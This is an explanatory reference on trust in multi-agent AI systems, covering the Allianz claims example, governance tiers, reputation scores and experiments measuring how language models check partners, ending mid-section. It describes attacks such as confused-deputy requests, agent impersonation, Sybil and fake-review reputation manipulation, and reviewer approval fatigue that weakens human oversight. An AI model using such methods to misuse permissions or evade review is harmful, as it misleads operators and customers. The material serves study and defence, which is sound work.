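# Trust in decisions made by multi-agent AI systems and the governance of their operators

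## What trusting a multi-agent decision involves

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more software agents whose messages or actions affect one another. Most agents now in use run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Organisations combine agents when a task has parts that need different data, tools or permissions. For example, one agent might read a document, another compare it with a database and a third prepare a payment. The final decision depends on every agent, the information they exchange and the people who set up the system and can stop it. Research on trust in such decisions draws on organisational psychology, studies of how people use automation and computer security.

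The insurer Allianz has run a system of this kind, Project Nemo, in Australia since July 2025. It handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an invented example in which Laura, a customer in Adelaide, loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the work. A coverage agent checks her policy, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, a payout agent calculates the amount, and a cyber agent monitors data security. An audit agent then reviews the process and writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says less than five minutes pass between the filing and this human review.

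Laura sees none of these steps. She relies on the insurer to get the facts of her case right and to correct the decision if it wrongly refuses her claim. The claims professional relies on the summary, and if that person reads nothing else, an omission by the audit agent can decide the claim before any human looks at it. The payout agent works from what the other agents pass on, so a wrong coverage result can produce a wrong amount even if the payout agent calculates correctly.

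Allianz has described people's role in this process in two ways. In the account of Laura's claim, people make every payout decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, a 2026 page about the same system, instead mentions that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers and that staff learn to challenge the agents' recommendations. The later page does not say that people have stopped approving payments. Still, reviewing rejections protects the customer, while reviewing payments protects the insurer from paying claims it does not owe.

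### Agents, operators and principals

Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step towards its task, acts through the tools it has and observes the outcome. Under this definition, software that answers a single prompt is not an agent. Some of Nemo's seven parts may not be agents either, since looking up the weather on a given day takes little planning. Industry uses the word more loosely, which makes agents harder to count.

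Two agents form a multi-agent system when a link connects them. A link is any channel through which one agent affects the other, such as a structured request between programs, a message in plain English, or a file that both can edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a result or a task to another. Delegation means that an agent hands over a task along with some of its own authority.

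The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, sets its permissions and can stop it, though European Union law uses the word more broadly. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the provider is the company that supplies the underlying model or system. In Laura's claim, Allianz is both operator and principal, because the seven agents work for the insurer and not for her. If she had asked her own AI assistant to file the claim, she would be that assistant's principal, and the system would include an eighth agent that Allianz does not control.

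### Trust and whether it is warranted

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not monitoring or control is possible. The paper concerns relations between two people at work, and it distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal runs little risk, and so does not need to trust the colleague. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news and be unwilling to bring it for that reason.

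In their model, a person's trustworthiness has three sources, which can vary independently. Ability is skill in a particular domain, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts. Ability applies easily to software. Benevolence and integrity fit less well, because the goodwill and principles that matter to Laura are mainly the insurer's, which is a good reason to examine operators as well as machines.

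In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See applied the idea of trust to people who work with automatic systems. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since someone may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, workers rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

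Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability, and specificity is how far that trust is directed at a particular part of the system. A claims manager who trusts "the AI" as a whole has trust with low specificity. If the weather agent is almost always right and the fraud agent is often wrong, the same level of trust in both will be too high or too low for at least one of them.

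Trust here means relying on another party's work without fully checking it, at some risk. Trustworthiness means that the reliance is warranted. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of risk and security in multi-agent systems, also draws this distinction. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the actual reliability of the thing trusted. Applied to an agent, "trust" describes only the program's behaviour, meaning that it acts on an incoming message without checking it.

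Allianz can use its management dashboards for calibration, since they compare the agents' outputs with actual claim outcomes. The comparison is less informative if the outputs influence the outcomes. If handlers accept most of the agents' recommendations, the two will mostly match whether or not the agents are right.

### Five kinds of trust

Trusting the result of Laura's claim involves trusting an agent's competence, its authority to act, its identity, the soundness of the combined result, and the operator's readiness to answer for harm. This five-part division is this reference's own.

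Competence is the most familiar part of this trust. The weather agent has to match the right storm to the right place and day every time. Reid and colleagues distinguish being able to succeed under given conditions from succeeding consistently across repeated trials, and language models are weaker on consistency. They invent answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their own confidence and react to small changes in wording. Good results on storms are also weak evidence of competence on fraud. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about people, noting that skill in technical analysis does not qualify someone to deal with an important customer.

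A competent agent can still lack authority. If the payout agent correctly works out AUD 250 and then sends the money itself, Laura may be content, but the agent has taken a decision that, on Allianz's first account, belongs to a person. Requests between agents make authority harder to check. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked or led into using its permissions on behalf of a program that lacks them. For example, a planner agent without access to payments could ask the payout agent to pay, and if the payout agent treats every request from inside the system as approved, it will send the money. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models especially prone to this, because training does not generally teach a model to question the authority behind an instruction.

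An agent's competence and authority are reasons to trust a message only if that agent really sent it. Raza and colleagues describe spoofing, which means faking credentials, and impersonation, which means posing as a known agent or user to gain access. An attacker with a stolen access key might send "cover confirmed" in the coverage agent's name. The system would then mishandle the claim even though the real coverage agent had made no mistake and had stayed within its permissions.

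Trust in the combined result can fail even when every agent is competent, authorised and genuine. Tiberio Caetano, the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, made the general point on an Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources page about the institute's 2025 report: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Suppose the weather agent confirms a storm over Adelaide on the day of the claim, the coverage agent confirms that the policy pays for food lost in storms, and the fraud agent finds nothing odd. All three are right, but the power company had cut power to Laura's street for planned maintenance, and no agent was assigned to check whether the storm caused the outage. Reid and colleagues call the lack of any check against the whole task a task verification gap.

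Handoffs can produce the same kind of failure. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes on the request accurately in ordinary prose, but the request doesn't include a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with what is usual for the company's travellers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form with required fields, the empty ones would have stopped the booking until someone asked the contractor. For insurance claims, Reid and colleagues suggest fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. However, a form catches a missing date more easily than a wrong one, and the maintenance case would still pass unless somebody had thought to add a field for the cause of the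 outage.

If a claim needs five correct steps, and each agent independently gets its step right 98% of the time, all five are right in 0.98⁵ of cases, or about 90%. Adding a checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. If each independently errs on 2% of cases, both err on 0.04%, but if they err on the same cases, the check adds nothing. These calculations leave out errors that grow as successive agents build on them.

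The operator's readiness to answer for harm is separate from how well the agents work. Dismissal and liability deter people but not software, so a person or an organisation has to be answerable in its place. An insurer with excellent agents could still leave a wrongly refused customer with nobody to complain to. Laura would be fairly safe with an insurer that ran mediocre agents but promptly corrected every mistake. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, she would be less vulnerable and would need less trust in the machines. Prompt correction is enough for AUD 250 of spoiled food, which money replaces, but not for harm that money cannot undo, or for a customer who never finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

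### Three tiers of governance

How much of this trust anyone can justify depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the channels between them and can shut the whole system down. Trust rests on provenance, since the organisation knows where each agent came from. Provenance largely settles identity and authority, but it is weaker evidence of competence and does not ensure that the combined result is right, as the wrong airport in the travel example shows. It can also provide less assurance than it seems to when the model comes from a supplier. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with teams that run agents, that a newer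 model can break a workflow that ran well on the older one. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents meet under a shared framework. Contracts set out obligations, dispute procedures and liability, while technical standards cover message formats, identity systems and monitoring. The members may draw up the framework themselves or accept the terms of a mediating party such as a marketplace. Trust is mediated, meaning that one firm relies on another's agent because both firms have accepted the same rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems and is routine because an international body sets the common framework. New weaknesses arise at the boundary between firms. Neither firm can inspect the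 other's agents or reverse a payment alone once it has crossed over, and a field labelled "authorised" may mean different things on each side.

In open environments, where no central body governs the agents, the default is distrust. A careful operator contains each interaction and trusts it only after verifying it. Past behaviour offers some evidence about a stranger's agent, and reputation scores are meant to quantify it, but good behaviour is easy to fake. According to Reid and colleagues, cryptographic standards for proving an agent's identity already exist, but there is no widely trusted public service that issues and checks such proofs.

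The tier depends on how the operator deploys the agents, regardless of how capable they are, and an operator can misjudge it. Reid and colleagues list Nemo among their federated examples, although its seven agents run inside one insurer and so look like singular governance. They group it with services that customers, or AI browsers acting for them, connect to after accepting the company's terms. If Laura's claim came from an unauthenticated assistant, the interaction would belong to the open tier, even though nothing inside the insurer had changed.

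### Four governance practices

Reid and colleagues single out four practices that come under particular strain when agents interact.

Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and which principal or operator is accountable for it. Good records are enough when there is one agent, but with seven the evidence is spread across several places, and sometimes no step was faulty, as with the storm and the planned maintenance. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. An agent that delegates should normally pass on a subset of its own permissions.

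Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. More agents produce more activity to review and spread the reasons for a decision across more records. After a big storm, a claims professional might face hundreds of finished summaries, each ready within minutes. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval wear down reviewers' scrutiny until they approve by reflex. One of their remedies is to slip known bad cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This tests whether human review works, which can't be assumed just because a reviewer is present.

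Evaluation means finding out whether the system is fit for its purpose, before launch and throughout its use. Testing each agent alone would miss the maintenance case, so the operator has to test the agents together, configured as they will run, over many rounds of interaction in realistic conditions. This takes a lot of work, because the number of possible states grows steeply with each added agent and the same starting point can lead to different results.

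An operator puts these practices into effect through a governing policy, a set of written and enforced rules on what its agents may do, who approves it, what must be logged and who is accountable for the result. Agencies in Singapore and the Five Eyes countries have published guidance for operators. Salesforce, which sells agent software, reports that only 54% of organisations have a central governance framework with formal oversight of their agents. In a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, 38% ranked core technical performance as their top priority in development, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

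None of the four practices makes an operator pay for harm. Attribution can identify who should answer for it, but whether that party does so depends on contracts, the law and its own conduct. Reid and colleagues do not cover legal doctrine.

### How common multi-agent systems are

Many organisations run agents, but far fewer seem to connect them on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026. Coding is the exception, since commercial coding tools start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also combine several agents, usually in stages. Often only one agent is active at a time and the original request is passed along in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues based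 their conclusion on conversations rather than a count, and their acknowledgements list only ten people for advice on industry practice.

Earlier, more systematic data are consistent with this. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues studied 20 cases through interviews and surveyed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 cases followed workflows that people had laid out in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems ran for no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and about 8% mainly served other software instead of people. That 8% is the closest measure of links between agents, though the software served includes ordinary internal services. More than half of the surveyed systems used several models, but a single agent can do this too, for example by sending easy steps to a cheaper model. The researchers' professional networks are probably overrepresented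 among the respondents.

A figure from Databricks, a data and AI company, seems to point the other way. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* reports that multi-agent systems grew by 327% in four months. The data are usage records from more than 20,000 organisations (Milburn, 2026, *Enterprise AI*), a far larger base than anyone else has. But the growth rate doesn't show what share of systems have several agents. If 1% of an organisation's systems did at the start, growth of 327% would bring the figure to a little over 4%. In the same data, 19% of organisations had deployed any agents at all.

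Surveys of managers report higher use of agents in general. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% of 500 senior executives told CrewAI, a seller of agent software, that their organisations already used agents. Much of the gap between this figure and 19% is probably due to differences in who was surveyed and what counted as an agent. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), based on more than 500 technical leaders, describes a move towards multi-step workflows that span teams, but a single agent could also carry these out. These results are compatible with the finding that coordination is rare, but they are older than the August 2026 report, so they cannot show whether coordination has spread since.

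Counts of deliberately built multi-agent systems leave out those that form by accident. Two employees' assistants that edit the same document, calendar or codebase meet Reid and colleagues' definition of a multi-agent system, even if nobody meant to connect them. The same is true when a customer's personal assistant starts writing to a company's service agent through a page meant for people. The company may then have rules for each of its own agents but none for the exchange, because it does not know the other party is an agent.

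## Measuring trust between agents with reputation scores and a survival game

When an agent receives another agent's work, it can use the work immediately or spend time and money checking it first. Researchers have measured trust between agents in two ways. Reputation systems, which date from the early years of online trading, use an agent's record to calculate how much others should rely on it. Newer experiments measure how much a language model actually relies on a partner, for example by counting how often it pays to check the partner's answers.

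### Scores from a track record

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that needs only two counts, the satisfactory and unsatisfactory dealings others have had with an agent:

score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

The score is named after the beta distribution, a probability curve for an unknown success rate, and equals the average of that curve. An agent with no record starts at 0.5. One success raises its score to 2/3, while seven successes and one failure give 8/10.

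An old record can mislead if the agent has changed, for instance because its provider has replaced the underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies all earlier counts each time a new result comes in. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9 and the one before that as 0.81. A factor of 1 leaves every result at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. Unlike the plain score, a score with a factor below 1 depends on the order of successes and failures.

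Both versions accept the ratings as given. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposes weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation. The algorithm was designed for file-sharing networks, where hostile members handed out fake files. Each member scores every other member by taking the number of good downloads it got from them and subtracting the number of bad ones, with negative results set to zero. It then divides each score by the total of all its scores, so that the trust it gives always adds up to 1 and nobody can inflate a friend's reputation with an enormous rating.

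Next, each member asks those it trusts about the members they know. If Ana places 0.8 of her trust in Ben and 0.2 in Carl, and they place 0.5 and 0.1 of theirs in Dora, then Ana's trust in Dora is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Repeating this with friends of friends, and so on, gives every member the same list of scores. In matrix form, each round replaces the list t with (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where C holds everyone's normalised ratings. The term ap gives a fixed share of trust, a, to a few members trusted from the start, such as the network's designers. Without it, a ring of hostile members who rate only each other would keep all the trust they received.

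In simulations where 40% of members were hostile and acted as a ring, about 87% of downloads were fake without reputation scores and about 10% with them. Spies, hostile members who earned trust by serving good files and then used it to raise the scores of partners who served fakes, did more damage. With about 500 good uploads, a group using spies could cause around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as a group whose members each mixed good and fake files. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with a member who sends a virus once in every hundred files. Under the beta formula, a member who sends 99 good files and one virus scores 0.98.

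### False identities and fresh accounts

These scores depend on identifying each agent correctly. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and by making honest sales first. One person can use software to run the same scheme under three identities.

Douceur named this kind of fraud in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He proved that without a central authority to verify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network could meet. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help. If a network admits anyone with five vouchers, an attacker who gets five identities in can admit as many more as it likes. A network could make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the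 weakest honest member can still run a hundred identities, and far more if the network doesn't test them all at once.

An agent can also escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name. With two successes and six failures, its beta score is 0.3, but a new account starts at 0.5. EigenTrust avoids this by starting newcomers at zero, but then nobody would ever choose them, so the simulated network sends 10% of its downloads to members with no trust. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of throwaway identities, serve one fake file from each and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making registration harder with a test that only humans can pass, but this is of little use where the legitimate members are themselves programs.

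*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the problem as a repeated game in which players meet at random, can cooperate or exploit each other, and can change names for free. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious, or players sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which established players treat every newcomer badly for a while, including honest ones. They proposed two alternatives. An entry fee would let others trust newcomers at once, but it would shut out people who expect to gain little. The other is a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community, which requires the kind of central authority that Douceur found necessary. For AI agents, that authority would have to issue pseudonyms to operators, since one operator can start a thousand agents.

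ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, has no such authority, so anyone can register an agent and rate the agents of others. It has run on Ethereum since January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated false identities. Without those reviewers' ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, had no valid feedback left. They inferred fraud from patterns of behaviour, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers. The cost of fraud is clearer, with a median of 5.5 cents to make or ruin a reputation on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

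*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, uses the same registries to argue that an operator needs a payment cap separate from reputation scores. A single top rating lifts the median rated agent's score above 90, a plausible threshold for trust. Even an honest score does not limit how much money a buyer's agent can lose by acting on it.

Reputation scores also depend on agents continuing to deal with those they distrust. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that applies the beta score to AI agents and tools and halves the weight of old ratings every three days. In simulations, Cairn detected lying agents almost perfectly when requests went out at random. When agents refused to use anyone with a low score, detection fell from 1.00 to 0.07, where 1 is perfect. The low-rated agents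 received no more work, so nobody collected the evidence that would have confirmed they were lying. The scores also failed abruptly once honest raters were no longer the majority.

### Chen's survival game

A reputation score estimates how reliable an agent is, but it doesn't show whether another agent acts on that estimate. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) measures this by making agents give something up for each check. Four agents, A to D, have to escape from an imaginary room by using a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent can see only its own puzzle. A public record lists which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle, without showing the answer.

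In each round an agent can pass, check or volunteer. An agent that checks pays one coin to see another puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteers submits a complete password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the volunteer, so relying on an unchecked answer can be fatal. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Its score is the number it has left if it survives and the team escapes, and zero otherwise.

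Agents A, B and C run on the language model under test. D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen sets. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so paying to see that puzzle means checking D. The other agents never see D make a mistake, but they may notice two conflicting answers to the fourth puzzle or see a volunteer die, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

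Some models check often by habit, so a raw count of checks would not separate caution from distrust. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones. In the main runs, the agents carry a written summary from game to game. If they check less than the memoryless copy after a string of good games, Chen counts the difference as trust.

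Chen tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The figures below are average checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Reliable partner | Change | Partner wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
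| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when D was always right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. Chen is inconsistent about GPT-5.4 mini, treating the drop in its checking as statistically distinguishable from zero in the main results but as indistinguishable from zero in the appendix.

One early mistake by D affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as its memoryless copy, even though D was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 kept part of their reduction in checking. Sonnet checked as little as it did with a partner who had never been wrong, which fits poorly with Chen's general statement that an early failure holds back trust. Sonnet did react to later failures. Its checks rose to 2.87 per game when D was right for three games and then wrong in games 4 and 5.

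Most of the headline reductions came from fewer checks on agents other than D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made 2.80 checks per game, of which only about 7%, or 0.2, were on D. Stopping those altogether would explain less than a tenth of its fall. Most of the checks it gave up were on the other copies of GPT-5.1. For Opus, D accounts for a little under a third of the fall. The reductions therefore measure growing reliance on a whole team that has done well, including D.

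### Why some models check the culprit and others the whole team

Chen also recorded what share of the checks went to D, which would be 25% if a model spread its checks evenly over the four puzzles. After D's single mistake in game 1, the share rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models normally look at the first two puzzles before the others, but they departed from that order to check D. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, the same as without memory. Neither of the smaller models singled D out.

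The experiment doesn't establish why the models differ, but the game provides reasons for both responses. A volunteer's death shows that one of four answers was wrong, so there is reason to check all of them. Conflicting answers to the fourth puzzle point to D, or to an arithmetic error by whoever checked it. A model that gives more weight to the conflict will concentrate on D, while one that gives more weight to the death will check all four answers.

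The difference also shrinks as evidence builds up. When D was wrong in both of the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. The Claude models thus appear to need more evidence before they single out a partner. Targeted checking takes less effort because it concentrates on the unreliable agent. Checking everyone is more useful when several agents might share a fault, as three copies of one model easily could.

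### Two failures in a row and two failures apart

Chen's schedules can be used to compare the models with the older formulas. If D plays 11 games and is wrong in two, its plain beta score is (9 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 10/13, or about 0.77, no matter which two.

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the 11 results have a combined weight of 6.86 after the last game. Failures in games 1 and 2 then weigh 0.35 and 0.39, which leaves 6.13 for the successes and gives a score of (6.13 + 1) / (6.86 + 2), or about 0.80. If the failures come in games 1 and 5 instead, the second weighs 0.53 and the score is about 0.79. The partner whose failures were spread out scores slightly lower because the second failure is more recent.

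The Claude models did the opposite, aiming more of their checks at D after consecutive failures than after scattered ones. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after failures in games 1 and 2, but 24% after failures in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents keep track of trust through short narratives in their written summaries. They write "D is unreliable" after two failures in a row, but seldom after two scattered ones.

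The contrast is less clear than it appears, because the Claude shares are averages over all the games in which D was right, while the two scores describe only the end of the run. D's record looks worst just after two opening failures, and the spread schedule includes three games that follow a single failure. Averaged over the same games, the forgetting score is 0.61 for the clustered failures and 0.62 for the spread ones. The Claude models' shares then differ in the direction the formula predicts, but the formula predicts almost no difference and Sonnet's share more than doubled. Chen also reports that late in the run, when the formula predicts the opposite, checks on D stayed high after clustered failures and fell back after spread ones.

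The experiment doesn't rule out another possible explanation. The formula counts every failure, but the agents can react only to failures they notice. In games 1 and 2 they still check often and have a good chance of catching D's wrong answer. By game 5, three good games may have led them to check less, so the second failure could go unnoticed or show up only as an unexplained death.

The pattern also does not hold for every cluster or every model. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, less than after the spread failures, partly because that average includes the three games before any failure. The forgetting score for this schedule ends at 0.77, lower than the 0.80 for failures in games 1 and 2. Consistent with these scores, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their last three games' checks at D after the later failures (92%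 and 43%) than after the earlier ones (82% and 21%). Opus did the opposite, with 39% after the later failures and 55% after the earlier ones.

### Whether less checking means more trust

Chen argues against several explanations other than trust for the fall in checking. If the agents had simply learned that checks are expensive, they would have cut back equally whatever D did, and most models didn't. This argument is weaker for Sonnet, because one early failure made no difference to how much it checked. The agents might have got better at the puzzles, but the puzzles were equally easy in every condition, and more skill at arithmetic wouldn't lead a model to single out D. Natural caution can't explain the results either, because the memoryless copy is just as cautious.

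The written summary raises a harder objection because it might work as an instruction to stop checking. Chen answers that trust based on experience consists of recording a partner's history and acting on it. That is reasonable for behavioural trust, but it leaves open what the agents have learned. Chen quotes an Opus agent that explained its decision by citing "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escapes in one round. This describes a routine that works for the team more than a judgement about D.

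The last objection is that the agents are only updating a probability, as the beta formula does. Chen accepts that this may be partly true and that it would still count as trust, but argues that counting evidence can't explain why the agents reacted more strongly to clustered failures. The strength of this reply depends on whether the agents noticed spread-out failures as often as clustered ones.

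Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model and the reliable-partner condition five times, so the margins of error are wide and the differences between models are descriptive. The puzzles use one- and two-digit numbers. D follows a script and can't apologise, explain a mistake or learn from it. The scores depend on one set of payoffs, and the findings apply to six dated releases, some of which their makers have already replaced.

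### Other ways to measure trust between models

Asking a model whether it trusts another would be simpler than running a game. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether the answers match how the model behaves. They first tried to build trust between two copies of a model, for example through three rounds of friendly conversation. They then measured it with an 18-question psychological survey, games in which the model could invest money with its partner, and attempts by the partner to change the model's answers to disputed questions. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

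The three measures had little correlation, or a strongly negative one, across the ways of building trust. Friendly conversation made the models easier to persuade even when the arguments were identical, and some models also reported much more trust in their partner. Buyl and colleagues suspect that this reported trust is largely flattery, since the partner was asking the questions. An operator therefore learns little from an agent's statement that it trusts another. Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour matters even more for software than for people.

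An agent must also be able to interpret a track record before it can act on it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested how often models could pick the most reliable of four partners from their past answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, most models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, several leading models stayed above 85%, but two small ones scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Small models can therefore learn something from a partner's history, and a model that keeps checking everyone may be failing to use what it has read.

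*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) provides the most exact measure so far. Chen's method shows whether an agent's checking changes with its partner's record, but not whether the agent checks the right amount. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result or help the partner. Every probability and cost follows from stated rules, so they could calculate the best choice at each step, taking into account how useful the information gained would be in later steps.

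The share of correct decisions ranged from 80.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the 324 scenarios. In a separate test with 36 pairs of partner histories, Claude Sonnet 5 was right about whether to change its decision in every pair, but chose the best action for both histories in only 86.1% of them. In one pair, the best policy was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a performance-based one after it failed. Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after success and an even more expensive guaranteed one after failure. It correctly chose more protection after the failure, but bought too much both times. A model could do equally well on Chen's measure and still buy too much protection.

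### Compulsory checking as a safety policy

Chen argues that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy, though regulators or cautious operators might want to require it. The main evidence is how the agents died. The table shows survival and causes of death across all the runs in which D sometimes failed.

| Model | Coins kept, reliable partner | Coins kept, failures in games 1 and 2 | Survival | Deaths from indecision |
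|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.87 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.68 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 83.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.38 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.92 | 74.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69 | 43.8% | 99% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst under every schedule. Rounds in which nobody volunteered caused 99% of its deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1%. GPT-5.1 lost more agents to wrong passwords, which caused 32% of its deaths, but it still did best under every schedule. The ranking of the other models varied with conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable but fell behind both Claude models when D failed in the first two games. Chen concludes that operators should choose models to suit the failures they expect.

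The results show that heavy checking can go with bad outcomes, but not that a rule requiring it would cause them. Nobody told Flash to check, and it may have checked and hesitated for the same reason, such as difficulty settling on an answer. A direct test would be to force GPT-5.1 to check every puzzle and see whether it still volunteered in time. GPT-5.4 mini's results also complicate the link between trust and success. It reduced its checking much less than the two Claude models did, but with a reliable partner it kept more coins than either because it checked little to begin with. The game kills an agent in every idle round, so delay is far more dangerous than in most office work.

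Chu and Huang's calculations support a narrower version of the argument, one that doesn't depend on deadly delays. In 32 of their scenarios the best choice was to skip a test, but Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 needless tests could not have improved the later decisions at all. In another case, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. A rule requiring every possible check would make all these purchases compulsory. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, so a rule that only reduced checking would be wrong too.

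A check is worthwhile when it could change the decision and the expected harm it prevents outweighs the resources and delay it requires. A claims agent that pays AUD 250 for spoiled food can reasonably accept a weather report from a source with a good record. For a payment that nobody can reverse, even a small chance of error may justify another check, and waiting a day may do almost no harm. Operators can learn which checks are useful by recording who checks whom and how often a check changes the result. Chen recommends keeping such records to detect a group of agents that keeps checking long after a fault has gone, or one that begins to suspect components that never failed.

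## How people judge answers that several agents agree on

A claims professional who reads that the coverage, weather and fraud agents all found a claim valid may see three separate reasons to approve it. Agreement can sway people even when it adds no evidence, which makes it harder to tell whether a human reviewer is checking independently.

### An experiment with one, three or five agents

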